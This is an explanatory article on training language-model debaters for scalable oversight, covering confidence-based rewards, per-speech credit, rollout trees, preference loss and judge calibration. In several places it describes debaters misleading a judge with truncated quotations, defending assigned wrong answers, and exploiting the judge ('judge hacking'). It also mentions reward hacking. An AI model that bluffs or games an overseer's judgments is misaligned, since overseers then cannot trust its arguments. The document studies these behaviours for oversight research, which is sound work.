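# Judge confidence as a reward for individual speeches in language-model debate training

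## What does it mean to reward a debater with a judge's confidence?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two copies of a language model argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and chooses an answer. Researchers train the model to debate better by adjusting it so that speeches that persuaded the judge become more likely. They can record the outcome of a debate as a final verdict, which only names the winner, or as the judge's confidence, which is the probability the judge gives to one of the answers.

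The method is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving an AI system useful feedback on work that its supervisor cannot check. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gave the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether a new draft is better than the old one, and so cannot reward the improvement. A second model rewarded for exposing faults in the first model's work might give the reader the information needed to judge it.

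### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent wins, following an instruction such as "pick the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one agent gains the other loses, and each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning. The paper proposes training the agents by self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself, as earlier programs had done to master Go.

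The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiment can settle. Irving and colleagues gave the example of choosing a holiday destination. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known none of this at the start, and each fact came from the agent who stood to gain by it. The debate continues until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

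This kind of debate can stay short because it follows only one of the many possible lines of argument. Irving and colleagues drew an analogy with complexity theory. They showed that perfect players could lead a judge with limited computing power to the right answer on problems in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. They did not expect real models to reach that limit, and they worried that people might hold some false beliefs that no argument would change.

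"AI safety via debate" reported one machine-learning experiment, which used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Two search programs had access to the full image, while the judge, a small image classifier, received only the pixels they chose to reveal, one per turn. One player claimed the true digit and the other a false one, both declared in advance. The judge identified 59.4% of the images from six random pixels. After a six-pixel debate, it chose the honest player on 88.9%, even when the dishonest player could pick the best of the nine possible lies. The classifier scored every digit, so the experiment already had a measure of the judge's confidence, but the rules used the scores only to decide which player won, however small the margin.

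### A story that the judge cannot read

Debate is meant for models that are more capable than their judges, and few such models existed in 2018. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, as a substitute for greater ability. In many later experiments with language models, this information is the text of a short story.

The stories and questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a data set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and most are fiction from Project Gutenberg. The question writers read each text in full. Five other people then tried each question with 45 seconds to skim the text or search it for a keyword. The hard half of the set consists of questions that most of these five got wrong, although readers without a time limit agreed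 on the answer. The readers without a time limit also marked which wrong option was the most tempting. In a separate check with new readers, the majority answer was right on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones, so an experimenter can be fairly sure which answer is correct.

For the hidden-passage task, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses hard four-option questions and keeps only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model read the story, and each defends one answer. The judge sees the question, the answers and the speeches, but only the parts of the story that the debaters quote. The experimenters check the quotations against the text. A debater can select passages that suit its case, but an invented passage will not count as verified.

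One of their questions asks why a family is travelling together. The first debater says that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character who looks forward to having as many babies as they like. The second says that they hope to make money, and quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. Each then accuses the other of misreading the quotation. The judge must work out which passage bears on the family's motive without being able to read the surrounding pages. Each debater speaks twice, first without seeing the other's opening and then in reply to it. The judge then picks a winner and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%.

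The task is convenient, but it gives the debaters a particular kind of advantage over the judge, which is access to a text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's lead over one-sided advice shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. This suggests that some of the gain comes from fetching evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. Such a debate also stops being useful after a certain length. Samuel Bowman noted in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that the debaters would eventually quote the entire story, and the judge could then read it and ignore them.

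### Arguing the wrong side

In the 2018 proposal, the agents chose their own answers and could choose the same one. Irving and colleagues considered this a safety feature because it meant nobody was training an agent to deceive. The hidden-passage experiments lose this feature because they assign the sides. One copy of the model always has to defend the wrong answer, so a model that trains on both sides does this half the time.

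Debaters are assigned sides because debate is intended for questions that no person can answer. No person knows which side is the honest one on such a question, so the reward has to work without that knowledge, and each answer needs an able advocate. An audience member asked Bowman why debaters should not defend only what they believe, as scientists do in peer review. He replied that one cannot assume a model will pick the side the evidence best supports, and compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. Assigning sides also provides a clean test of whether honesty is the winning strategy. If an honest debater can beat any liar, then a model trained well enough to win should end up honest when it is free to choose.

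That last step is an inference, and experiments with assigned sides do not test it. Newer designs come closer to the original. Elasky and colleagues let one model propose its own answer and a second agree or disagree. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. They also let the first debater choose its answer, but the second, a critic, gains only when the judge turns against that answer.

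### Verdict and confidence

These experiments use two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In preference training, the data pairs two outputs for the same prompt, with one marked as better, and training makes the better output more likely and the worse one less likely.

For both, a verdict alone is a crude signal. Suppose the debater arguing for the missionaries tries four different closing speeches, and the judge ends at a different confidence each time. The last column below uses one simple scale, the judge's probability for the missionary answer minus its probability for the other answer.

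| Judge's final confidence in the missionary answer | Reward from the verdict | Reward from the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | −1 | −0.02 |
| 51% | +1 | +0.02 |
| 75% | +1 | +0.50 |
| 99% | +1 | +0.98 |

When the reward depends only on the judge's verdict, a speech that barely wins earns as much as one that leaves the judge in no doubt, so training does not favor the more convincing speech. A two-point shift in the judge's confidence across the midpoint, which may be only noise, also flips the reward from one extreme to the other. Using confidence as the reward avoids both problems because it preserves the order of all four speeches and the distances between them.

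In Bowman's example, when the judge is 75% sure of answer A, debater A gets a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. The judge may also stay at 50-50 even after debater A has clearly argued better, if A's evidence is not fully satisfactory, and then neither debater earns anything. A judge who must name a winner would have to reward one of them. Bowman would rather see many debates end undecided than have the judge settle confidently on a wrong answer.

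Researchers can get a graded reward without asking the judge for a probability. Kenton and colleagues run their judge on each debate eight times and reward each debater with its share of the votes. If six of the eight votes go to the first debater, it receives 0.75 and its opponent receives 0.25. The equivalent in preference training is to record how much better one speech did than the other. Arnesen and colleagues, whose judge produces probabilities, alter the standard method because it records only which speech was better and discards the size of the difference.

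Rewarding a debater with the judge's confidence helps only if that confidence tracks the judge's accuracy. A judge who reports 99% whenever a speech sounds forceful would give the debater a detailed but misleading signal. Some evidence suggests that confidence carries information that a verdict lacks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that highly confident judgments after a debate were more reliable.

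### Which speech earned the win?

A graded reward still leaves a second problem, because a debate contains several speeches but ends with one number. Suppose debater A opens with a well-chosen quotation, which raises the judge's confidence in A from 50% to 85%, and then misreads its opponent in the second speech, which lowers it to 70%. A still wins, so a reward for the verdict strengthens both speeches equally, even though the second hurt A's case. A reward for the final 70% does the same, but less strongly. Over thousands of debates, good speeches will appear in wins more often than bad ones, so the model can still learn, but slowly, and it will also pick up bad habits that happened to occur alongside good ones.

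The training needs a score for each individual speech. Arnesen and colleagues get one by continuing the debate from that speech and taking the judge's confidence at the end. Another method is to measure the judge's confidence before and after the speech and credit the speech with the difference, called the confidence gain. No known study has trained opposed debaters on the judge's confidence measured after every speech; those that use confidence take it from the end of the debate. The holiday example shows one reason to be cautious about interim measurements. The judge favours Bali after the second statement and Alaska after the third, and Irving and colleagues warned against stopping at either point merely because the judge felt sure.

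### Winning and finding the truth

The experiments measure win rate and judge accuracy, which are easy to confuse. Win rate is how often a debater persuades the judge, so it measures how good the debater has become at its own objective. Only judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge favours the correct answer, shows whether debate is useful to a supervisor.

To measure win rate, Arnesen and colleagues hold a tournament between versions of the debater saved at different stages of training. Each pair debates every question twice, switching sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. A version wins if the judge's average confidence in it over the two rounds is above 50%. The results are used to calculate Elo scores. The transcript format in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) has a similar swap,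 in which debaters A and B exchange answers.

When judge accuracy is measured, each version of the debater debates a copy of itself. If a strong debater with the wrong answer faced a weak one with the right answer, the judge's mistakes would partly reflect the difference in skill. When the debaters are equally skilled and the judge favours the correct answer, this shows that the correct answer was easier to argue for.

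A debater can win more often without making the judge more accurate. If it learns to sound certain, it may beat all its earlier versions, but when it debates a copy of itself, both sides sound certain and the judge is no closer to the truth. Arnesen and colleagues make this point about any easy tactic that works equally well for true and false claims. A debater that learns to find better quotations should help the judge, provided that the story contains better quotations for the true answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) formally separates the two quantities. The debaters' payoffs sum to zero regardless of the debate error, which measures how far the outcome is from the true answer.

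Nobody rewards these debaters for judge accuracy itself. When sides are assigned, such a reward would encourage the debater with the wrong answer to lose, and the judge would no longer hear the best case for each side. It would also require an answer key. The experimenters have one for the stories, but they use it to mark the results, not to reward the debaters, because debate is meant for questions that have no key. Kenton and colleagues treat their mathematics problems the same way, and remark that anyone who had such labels would simply train on them. Any increase in judge accuracy therefore has to be a by-product of two models trying to win.

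To find out how much the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a model argues without an opponent for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. A 2023 study with human debaters introduced consultancy as a baseline. Michael describes it as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

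## How can one speech in a longer debate get its own reward?

Researchers can score a single speech in four ways. They can give every speech the judge's confidence at the end of the debate, use the confidence just after the speech, use the gain in confidence from just before the speech to just after it, or finish the debate from that speech one or more times and average the final confidences. If the speeches are numbered from 1 to T, B_t is the judge's confidence in debater A's answer after speech t, B_0 is the confidence before anyone has spoken, and B_T is the confidence at the end. The judge's confidence in debater B's answer is 1 − B_t, so every rise for one debater is an equal fall for the other.

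### Four scores for the same speech

Suppose debater A can open in two ways. It can bluff by cutting off a quotation just before the words that reverse its meaning. This raises the judge's confidence in A from 0.5 to 0.8, but the opponent then quotes the rest of the sentence, and confidence falls to 0.3 by the end of the debate. Or A can quote a sound but less striking passage, which raises confidence from 0.5 to 0.6. The opponent has no good answer, and the debate ends with confidence at 0.65.

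| Score for A's speech | Formula | Bluff | Sound speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final confidence, given to every speech | B_T | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Interim confidence | B_t | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Confidence gain of this speech alone | B_t − B_(t−1) | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| This gain plus all later gains | B_T − B_(t−1) | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| Rollout-estimated confidence | average B_T over several endings | 0.30 | 0.65 |

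The last row assumes that every ending resembles the one described. Only the interim confidence and the speech's own gain favour the bluff, because both are measured before the opponent replies.

Most debate training has based the reward on the result at the end of the debate. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used reinforcement learning to train a debater based on the language model Claude 2. The judge model gave each of the two answers a logit, the raw score behind its probability. The reward for each speech was the logit of the answer it defended minus the logit of the other answer. Each debater spoke only once, without seeing the opposing speech, so the reward did not have to cover several speeches by the same debater.

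In longer debates, several speeches can share one reward. Kenton and colleagues, who reward debaters with a share of the judge's votes, give the first debater's rebuttal the same reward as its original solution. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, also took their rewards from a judge who read the transcript. In their four-speech debates about mathematics, the critic learned to agree with the proposed solution in its first speech and attack it in its last. Such a reward does not distinguish the early agreement from the later attack.

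The idea of using confidence gain as a reward comes from work on persuasion. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) train a persuader with no opponent, rewarding it for the change in a simulated listener's belief after each turn. They don't reward the level of belief because that would reward the persuader for receptiveness it had not created.

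The same objection applies to interim confidence in debate. If a strong opening leaves the judge at 0.85 and a clumsy closing speech lowers that to 0.80, the closing speech still scores 0.80. Adding up the scores also rewards a debater for being ahead early. If confidence starts at 0.5 and then moves to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the debater earns 2.4 in total. If it starts at 0.5 and then moves to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the total is 1.8, although the judge ends up equally convinced.

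Arnesen and colleagues use the rollout-estimated confidence.

### Why the later gains have to count

In the sum of all the gains in a debate, every interim confidence appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

(B_1 − B_0) + (B_2 − B_1) + … + (B_T − B_(T−1)) = B_T − B_0

No debater can influence B_0, so a debater that maximises this sum also maximises the final confidence. If the reward for speech t is its own gain plus all later gains, the terms cancel in the same way and leave B_T − B_(t−1). B_(t−1) is already fixed when the debater chooses speech t, so this reward ranks the possible speeches exactly as the final confidence does. Liu and colleagues credit each turn in this way.

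The sum has to include the changes that follow the opponent's speeches. If each debater were rewarded only for the gains from its own speeches, A would earn 0.3 for the bluff and B would earn 0.5 for exposing it. Both would receive a positive reward even though one of them has to lose, and A would have an incentive to bluff again. Rewarding a speech only for its own gain also discourages honest concessions. A debater that admits a weak point to make the rest of its case more credible immediately lowers the judge's confidence in its side, and the benefit is credited to a later speech.

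In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved a general result in reinforcement learning about rewards of this form. In *potential-based reward shaping*, a function Φ, called a potential, assigns a number to every state of the task. The designer adds to the reward for each step the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total reward changes by Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last. The agent cannot control the first state. If it also cannot affect the potential of the last state, shaping adds the same amount to the total reward for every strategy and does not change which strategy is best.

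The usual way to ensure this is to set the potential of the last state to zero. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one, so any potential left there would distort the total reward.

Confidence gains fit this pattern exactly when the debater's aim is to maximise the final confidence. Suppose the original reward is B_T, given once at the end, and the potential is B_t while the debate is running and zero once it is over. Every speech before the last then earns B_t − B_(t−1), and the last earns B_T + 0 − B_(T−1), which is also its confidence gain. The gains therefore spread the reward for final confidence across the speeches without changing the debater's aim, provided that the opponent's strategy stays the same while the debater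 looks for its best reply.

The guarantee fails if a designer adds the gains to a separate reward for the verdict. The total is then the verdict reward plus B_T − B_0, and a debater might accept a slightly lower chance of winning in return for more lopsided wins. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their system, which combines gains with a reward for the listener's decision. The final belief varies between conversations, so the gains can change which strategy is best, and the designers have to keep the weight on the gains moderate.

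The theorem also concerns only totals. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop may earn positive rewards, but no strategy can raise its total by going round the loop. Likewise, a debater cannot raise its total by losing its lead and winning it back, as long as the loss is deducted. When each speech receives only its own gain as a reward, training does not maximise the total, so the theorem no longer rules out this strategy.

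Counting all the later gains adds noise. The score B_T − B_(t−1) removes the effect of everything said before the speech but, like the final confidence, still includes chance variation in everything said afterwards. If the opponent blunders in its last speech, A's opening gets some of the credit. The speech's own gain avoids that noise, but only because it leaves out the reply.

An established remedy is to reward each step by how much it changes the expected final result. *TRACE* (2026), which applies this idea to language-model agents, cites a definition by Setlur and colleagues for reasoning problems, in which a step's reward is the change it makes to the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer. In debate, the reward would be the change in the judge's expected final confidence, rather than in its current confidence. A's bluff would then get a reward of −0.2 as soon as A makes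 it, if the estimate correctly accounts for the reply.

### When is the interim confidence enough?

A speech's own gain would be a safe reward if the judge's interim confidence already equalled the expected final one:

B_t = the average of B_T over all the ways the current debaters might continue from speech t

This always holds after the last speech, because nothing remains to be said. It also holds in Radhakrishnan's format once both speeches have been given. At earlier points, the judge would have to foresee the opponent's reply, which is difficult. A judge who could do so would drop to 0.3 confidence on hearing the bluff.

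A well-calibrated judge can still reward a bluff. Suppose debaters use the same kind of quotation in debates about five stories. The quotation is sound in four and a bluff in the fifth, and the opponent's reply always reveals which. A calibrated judge's confidence moves to 0.8 after the quotation, then ends at 1 in the four sound cases and at 0 in the fifth, so the final confidence also averages 0.8. But the debater has read the story and knows when it is bluffing. Every continuation of the fifth debate ends at 0, yet the interim confidence still gives the bluff a reward of 0.8.

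Finishing the debate therefore gives the judge information it lacks when the speech ends. The opponent has also read the story, and its reply shows whether the speech holds up against an informed answer. Training can also make the judge miscalibrated if debaters learn to use this kind of quotation in more of the stories where it misleads and the judge still moves to 0.8.

### Branching rollouts

Arnesen and colleagues estimate the judge's final confidence with a small tree of debates. In their two-round format, the debaters write each round's speeches at the same time. For each debate, the researchers choose one debater as the target, whose speeches will be scored.

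1. The target writes two alternative openings, and the opponent writes one.
2. This produces two versions of the first round, which share the opponent's opening. In each version, the target writes two alternative closing speeches and the opponent writes one.
3. The result is four finished transcripts. The judge reads each one and gives its confidence in the target's answer.
4. A closing speech appears in only one transcript and takes the confidence from it. An opening appears in two transcripts and takes the average.

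Suppose that the judge's confidence is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two transcripts that begin with the first opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two that begin with the second. The first opening scores 0.7 and the second 0.4. The tree yields three preference pairs, each with two speeches written in response to the same prompt:

| Pair | Better speech | Worse speech | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two openings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
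| Closing speeches after the first opening | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Closing speeches after the second opening | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The pairing matters as much as the averaging. A reward based on the judge's raw final confidence would favour the closing speech that scored 0.6 over the one that scored 0.5, although its only advantage may have been that it followed a better opening. In the tree, the speech that scored 0.6 is the worse of its pair and the one that scored 0.5 is the better of its own, so the model can learn to make the best of a weak position.

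Both debaters speak in each round, so a change in the judge's interim confidence over the round mixes the effects of two speeches. The tree also avoids this problem because it compares two versions of the target's opening against the same opposing opening. Any difference must then come from the target's speech or from what follows it.

The method handles the bluffing problem better in openings than in closing speeches. An opponent can expose a misleading opening in the second round, which lowers the opening's score. Nobody can answer a closing speech, because the opponent writes its own at the same time. The reward for a truncated quotation in a closing speech therefore depends on how the judge interprets it without a rebuttal.

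Each opening's score is also rough, because it averages only two endings. *ForkGRPO* (2026) shows how large the error can be in a different task, solving school mathematics problems. It estimates how likely a partly finished solution is to succeed, and compares estimates from a few continuations with estimates from 32. With two continuations, the average error was 0.29, and the estimates agreed on whether a step had helped or hurt in 74.4% of cases. With eight, the error fell to 0.07 and agreement rose to 92.3%. Two endings may be more informative in debate, because a judge's probability probably varies less between endings than success on a mathematics problem does, but Arnesen and colleagues do not report a comparable check.

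Producing more endings requires generating more text. In a full tree, every additional turn by the target doubles the number of transcripts, so a debate with five such turns would need 32 transcripts and yield 31 pairs. Kenton and colleagues avoid the doubling by branching at a single randomly chosen turn. *AT²PO* (2026) describes a similar tree for agents that act over many turns. Like Arnesen and colleagues, it passes the final rewards back from the ends of the branches, but it gives more weight to branches where the model was less certain what to write instead of taking a plain average.

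With two turns, the tree is small enough to be practical. Arnesen and colleagues built one tree for each side of 1,252 questions, which gave them 7,512 pairs. They trained the model on these pairs and used the trained model to build new trees, which added another 7,512 pairs. Then they went back to the original model and trained it on both sets.

### From scores to training

The pairs feed a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference training. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the training. For a speech y written in response to a prompt x, let

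h(y) = log π_θ(y given x) − log π_ref(y given x)

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the speech, and π_ref is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it. A positive h means that training has made the speech more likely. Standard DPO takes a better speech y_w and a worse speech y_l and maximises

log σ(β h(y_w) − β h(y_l))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. The formula does not account for the size of the difference between the two speeches.

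Arnesen and colleagues replace the label "better" with a target probability. If r(y) is the score of a speech, then for two speeches y_0 and y_1:

- The target preference is P = σ(γ r(y_0) − γ r(y_1)).
- The model's own preference is P_θ = σ(β h(y_0) − β h(y_1)).
- The loss is H(P, P_θ) + α × (supervised loss on the better speech).

H is the cross-entropy, −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ), which is lowest when the model's preference P_θ equals the target P. The constant γ sets how strong a preference a given difference in score produces. The debate training used γ = 7, β = 0.5 and α = 0.005. Nvidia researchers published a very similar loss, called reward-aware preference optimization, at about the same time.

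The small last term is meant to make the better speech more probable in absolute terms, since the rest of the loss only compares the two speeches. In the published formula, this term is +α π_θ(y_w). Minimising it would make the better speech less probable, so the sign must be negative for the term to do what Arnesen and colleagues intend.

In the worked example, the openings scored 0.7 and 0.4, so their target is σ(7 × 0.3) = σ(2.1), or about 0.89. The target for either pair of closing speeches is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. A pair that scored 0.51 and 0.49 would get a target of σ(0.14), or about 0.53, which is close to no preference.

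These targets also limit how much training favors the better speech in each pair. Ignoring the small last term and the influence of other pairs, the loss for the two openings is lowest when β times the difference in h equals 2.1. With β = 0.5, the difference in h is then 4.2, so the odds of the better opening against the worse one have grown by a factor of about 67. For the pair that scored 0.51 and 0.49, the factor is only about 1.3. Standard DPO has no such limit, because its loss keeps falling as the difference in h grows, even when the judge barely preferred one speech to the other.

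### Probability, log-probability or logit

The score r does not have to be the judge's confidence itself. Arnesen and colleagues compared three ways of computing it from the estimated confidence C, along with ordinary binary labels:

- *Probability*: r = C. The target is σ(γC_0 − γC_1).
- *Log-probability*: r = log C. The target is C_0^γ / (C_0^γ + C_1^γ).
- *Logit*: r = log(C / (1 − C)), the logarithm of the odds. With γ = 1, the target is the probability that the first speech wins and the second loses, given that exactly one of them wins.
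- *Binary*: the speech with the higher confidence gets a target of 1, however small its lead. The other three formulas approach this as γ grows without limit.

The differences appear when the same ten-point lead occurs at different confidence levels. The table shows the difference in r before it is multiplied by γ.

| Confidence after the two speeches | Probability | Log-probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
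| 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 and 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.50 |

The probability reward is the same for all four pairs. The log-probability reward gives the most weight to improving a losing position. The logit reward gives extra weight to changes at both extremes, so a debater gains a lot by moving a nearly convinced judge to near certainty. This makes the reward sensitive to small errors in the judge's most confident answers. Radhakrishnan's reward, the difference between two logits, also uses the logit scale.

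Arnesen and colleagues trained one model with each of the four and let the models debate each other. They also included the starting model, which had learned only by imitating earlier debate transcripts.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model | Against binary labels | Against the probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 76% | 71% | 42% |
| Log-probability | 79% | 67% | 41% |

The probability reward performed best, and Arnesen and colleagues used it for their main experiment. Its lead over the other two graded rewards is modest and rests on a single round of training for each. Its lead over binary labels is larger. That may be because graded targets preserve the size of the judge's preference, or because they keep training from pushing the model too far towards one speech in a pair. Arnesen and colleagues chose γ so that the three graded rewards put the same total weight on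 the better speeches, but binary labels always put full weight on them. Training a model with the same softened target for every pair, such as 0.8, would show how much of the gain comes from the judge's confidence and how much from gentler training.

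## Is a judge's stated confidence reliable enough to train on?

Arnesen and colleagues wanted a probability for each answer from OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, but its probabilities were too overconfident to use, so they had to train a judge before they could train debaters. The size of this problem depends partly on which of several possible numbers an experimenter uses as the model's confidence.

### Four ways to read a confidence

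The simplest way to get a judge's confidence is to ask it to end its answer with a percentage, such as "Debater A, 70%". This works with any model, but the percentages are often too high and tend to fall on a few round numbers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A judge like that gives almost every speech the same score, so the debater has little to learn from.

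An experimenter can also calculate the judge's confidence from its token probabilities. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose that when the judge is about to name the winner, debater A's name has a probability of 0.62 and debater B's has 0.31. The judge's confidence in A is then 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.31), or about 0.67. This number can take any value between 0 and 1, but in an untuned model it may be close to 0 or 1 in nearly every debate. Many companies also keep these probabilities private. Hsiao (2026) notes in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Claude models have never returned them and that Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro.

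The two methods can be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that states its confidence as a decimal. The experimenter reads the probability the model gives each possible first digit after the decimal point and takes the weighted average, counting each digit as the middle of its range. If the digit 8 has a probability of 0.6 and the digit 6 has 0.4, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.77. With this method, two speeches that would both have earned a stated 80% can get different scores.

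An experimenter can also use the difference between two logits, as Radhakrishnan did. This difference contains the same information as the token probabilities but has no upper or lower limit. A confidence of 90% becomes 2.2, 99% becomes 4.6 and 99.9% becomes 6.9, so an overconfident judge distorts the reward more on this scale.

Finally, an experimenter can run the judge several times and count the votes, as Kenton and colleagues do. Eight votes allow only nine different scores. If a judge would favour debater A in 70% of many runs, the share in eight runs has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. More votes reduce this error but take more compute. They don't correct a mistake that the judge makes in every run, which produces a unanimous vote for the wrong debater.

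*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three of these signals on a small OpenAI model's answers to 50 difficult science questions. The share of repeated answers that agreed had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for a token probability. The sample was too small to show which signal was best, and none was reliable on its own. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can also be well calibrated on one signal and poorly calibrated on another. An experimenter can therefore infer little about a judge's stated percentages from a good result for its token probabilities.

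### Calibration and the Brier score

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should favour the correct answer in 80% of the debates where it reports 80% confidence. A common measure, the expected calibration error, groups judgments by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

A calibrated judge can still be useless for training. If the order of the answers is random, a judge that gives each answer 50% in every debate is perfectly calibrated, but it never prefers one speech to another. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects both calibration and how well the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the judge gave to an answer, and o is 1 if that answer was correct and 0 if it was not. The table shows four judges, each of which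 gives the same confidence in all ten of its debates.

| Confidence in the chosen answer | Correct choices out of ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 6 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 6 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.09 |

The first three judges are equally accurate, but the third does worse than a judge who always says 50%, because a confident mistake scores 0.81 (lower is better) and being confident when right lowers the score only a little. A judge gets the lowest expected score by stating the true probability. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses this property to train models to state their confidence. If an answer has a 0.667 probability of being correct, the model does best by writing 67%.

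A better prompt can also improve calibration. Hsiao warned the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and asked it to argue for both possible answers before deciding. On a set of fact-checking tasks, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Newer models kept their accuracy with this prompt, while models from before 2025 lost some. For recent GPT models, stated percentages were also more reliable than token probabilities on subjective tasks, contrary to the usual advice. Hsiao's judges assessed single texts, with no rival advocates trying to persuade them, so the result may not apply to debate.

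### Training GPT-4-Turbo to judge

The NYU group that includes Arnesen and colleagues tried measuring the confidence of an untuned GPT-4-Turbo judge with both stated percentages and token probabilities. In preliminary experiments with one speech per side, the probabilities of the debaters' names clustered near 0 and 1, and the stated percentages were only loosely related to how often the judge was right.

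The untuned judge also agreed too readily with a lone consultant. Arnesen and colleagues found that, before any consultant had been trained to persuade it, the judge sided with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants defended the correct answer only half the time. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, it must have accepted at least 44% of the wrong ones.

Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human judgments from earlier experiments. The final training set contained 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts. For each one, the model learned to produce the human judge's choice of winner and confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. They estimate that about 10% of the human verdicts were wrong.

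In the preliminary experiments, this kind of training raised judge accuracy from 69% to 74% and lowered the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.17. The initial score was worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 50% confidence. If both measurements come from the same debates, it was also close to the 0.31 that a judge with 69% accuracy would get by always claiming complete certainty. Always reporting 69% would have scored 0.21. After training, the judge's score was better than the 0.19 it would have got by always reporting 74%, so its confidence helped distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

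Tuning also removed two other weaknesses. The judge no longer favoured consultants, and superficial additions to a speech no longer raised its error rate. Before tuning, they had raised it by 10 percentage points.

The judge had learned to state its confidence as a percentage, but the probabilities it assigned to the debaters' names were better calibrated than those percentages. This surprised the group, who suggested that learning to express doubt in the percentage had also made the model less certain about which name to write.

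Human judgments also produced better calibration than gold labels, which record only the correct answer. The group thought this was probably because human judgments convey uncertainty. When a transcript would leave a careful reader unsure, a person might give the correct debater 60%, while a gold label only marks that debater as correct. A large enough set of gold labels could also teach calibration, because similar transcripts would have different answers, but the group had relatively few transcripts.

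Training a judge on human judgments makes its confidence closer to a prediction of what a person would conclude, including on questions where people tend to be wrong. Debaters trained against this judge therefore learn what persuades people like those who made the judgments. Anthropic's 2023 experiment instead used a judge trained on correct answers.

### Do judges change their minds for good reasons?

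A judge whose confidence is well calibrated on finished debates may still not respond sensibly as it reads. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests this by asking judges for an answer and a confidence before and after each debate. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical subjects. One pair is about whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three speeches of up to 100 words. No text was hidden from the judge, but the judge had less knowledge or ability than the debaters.

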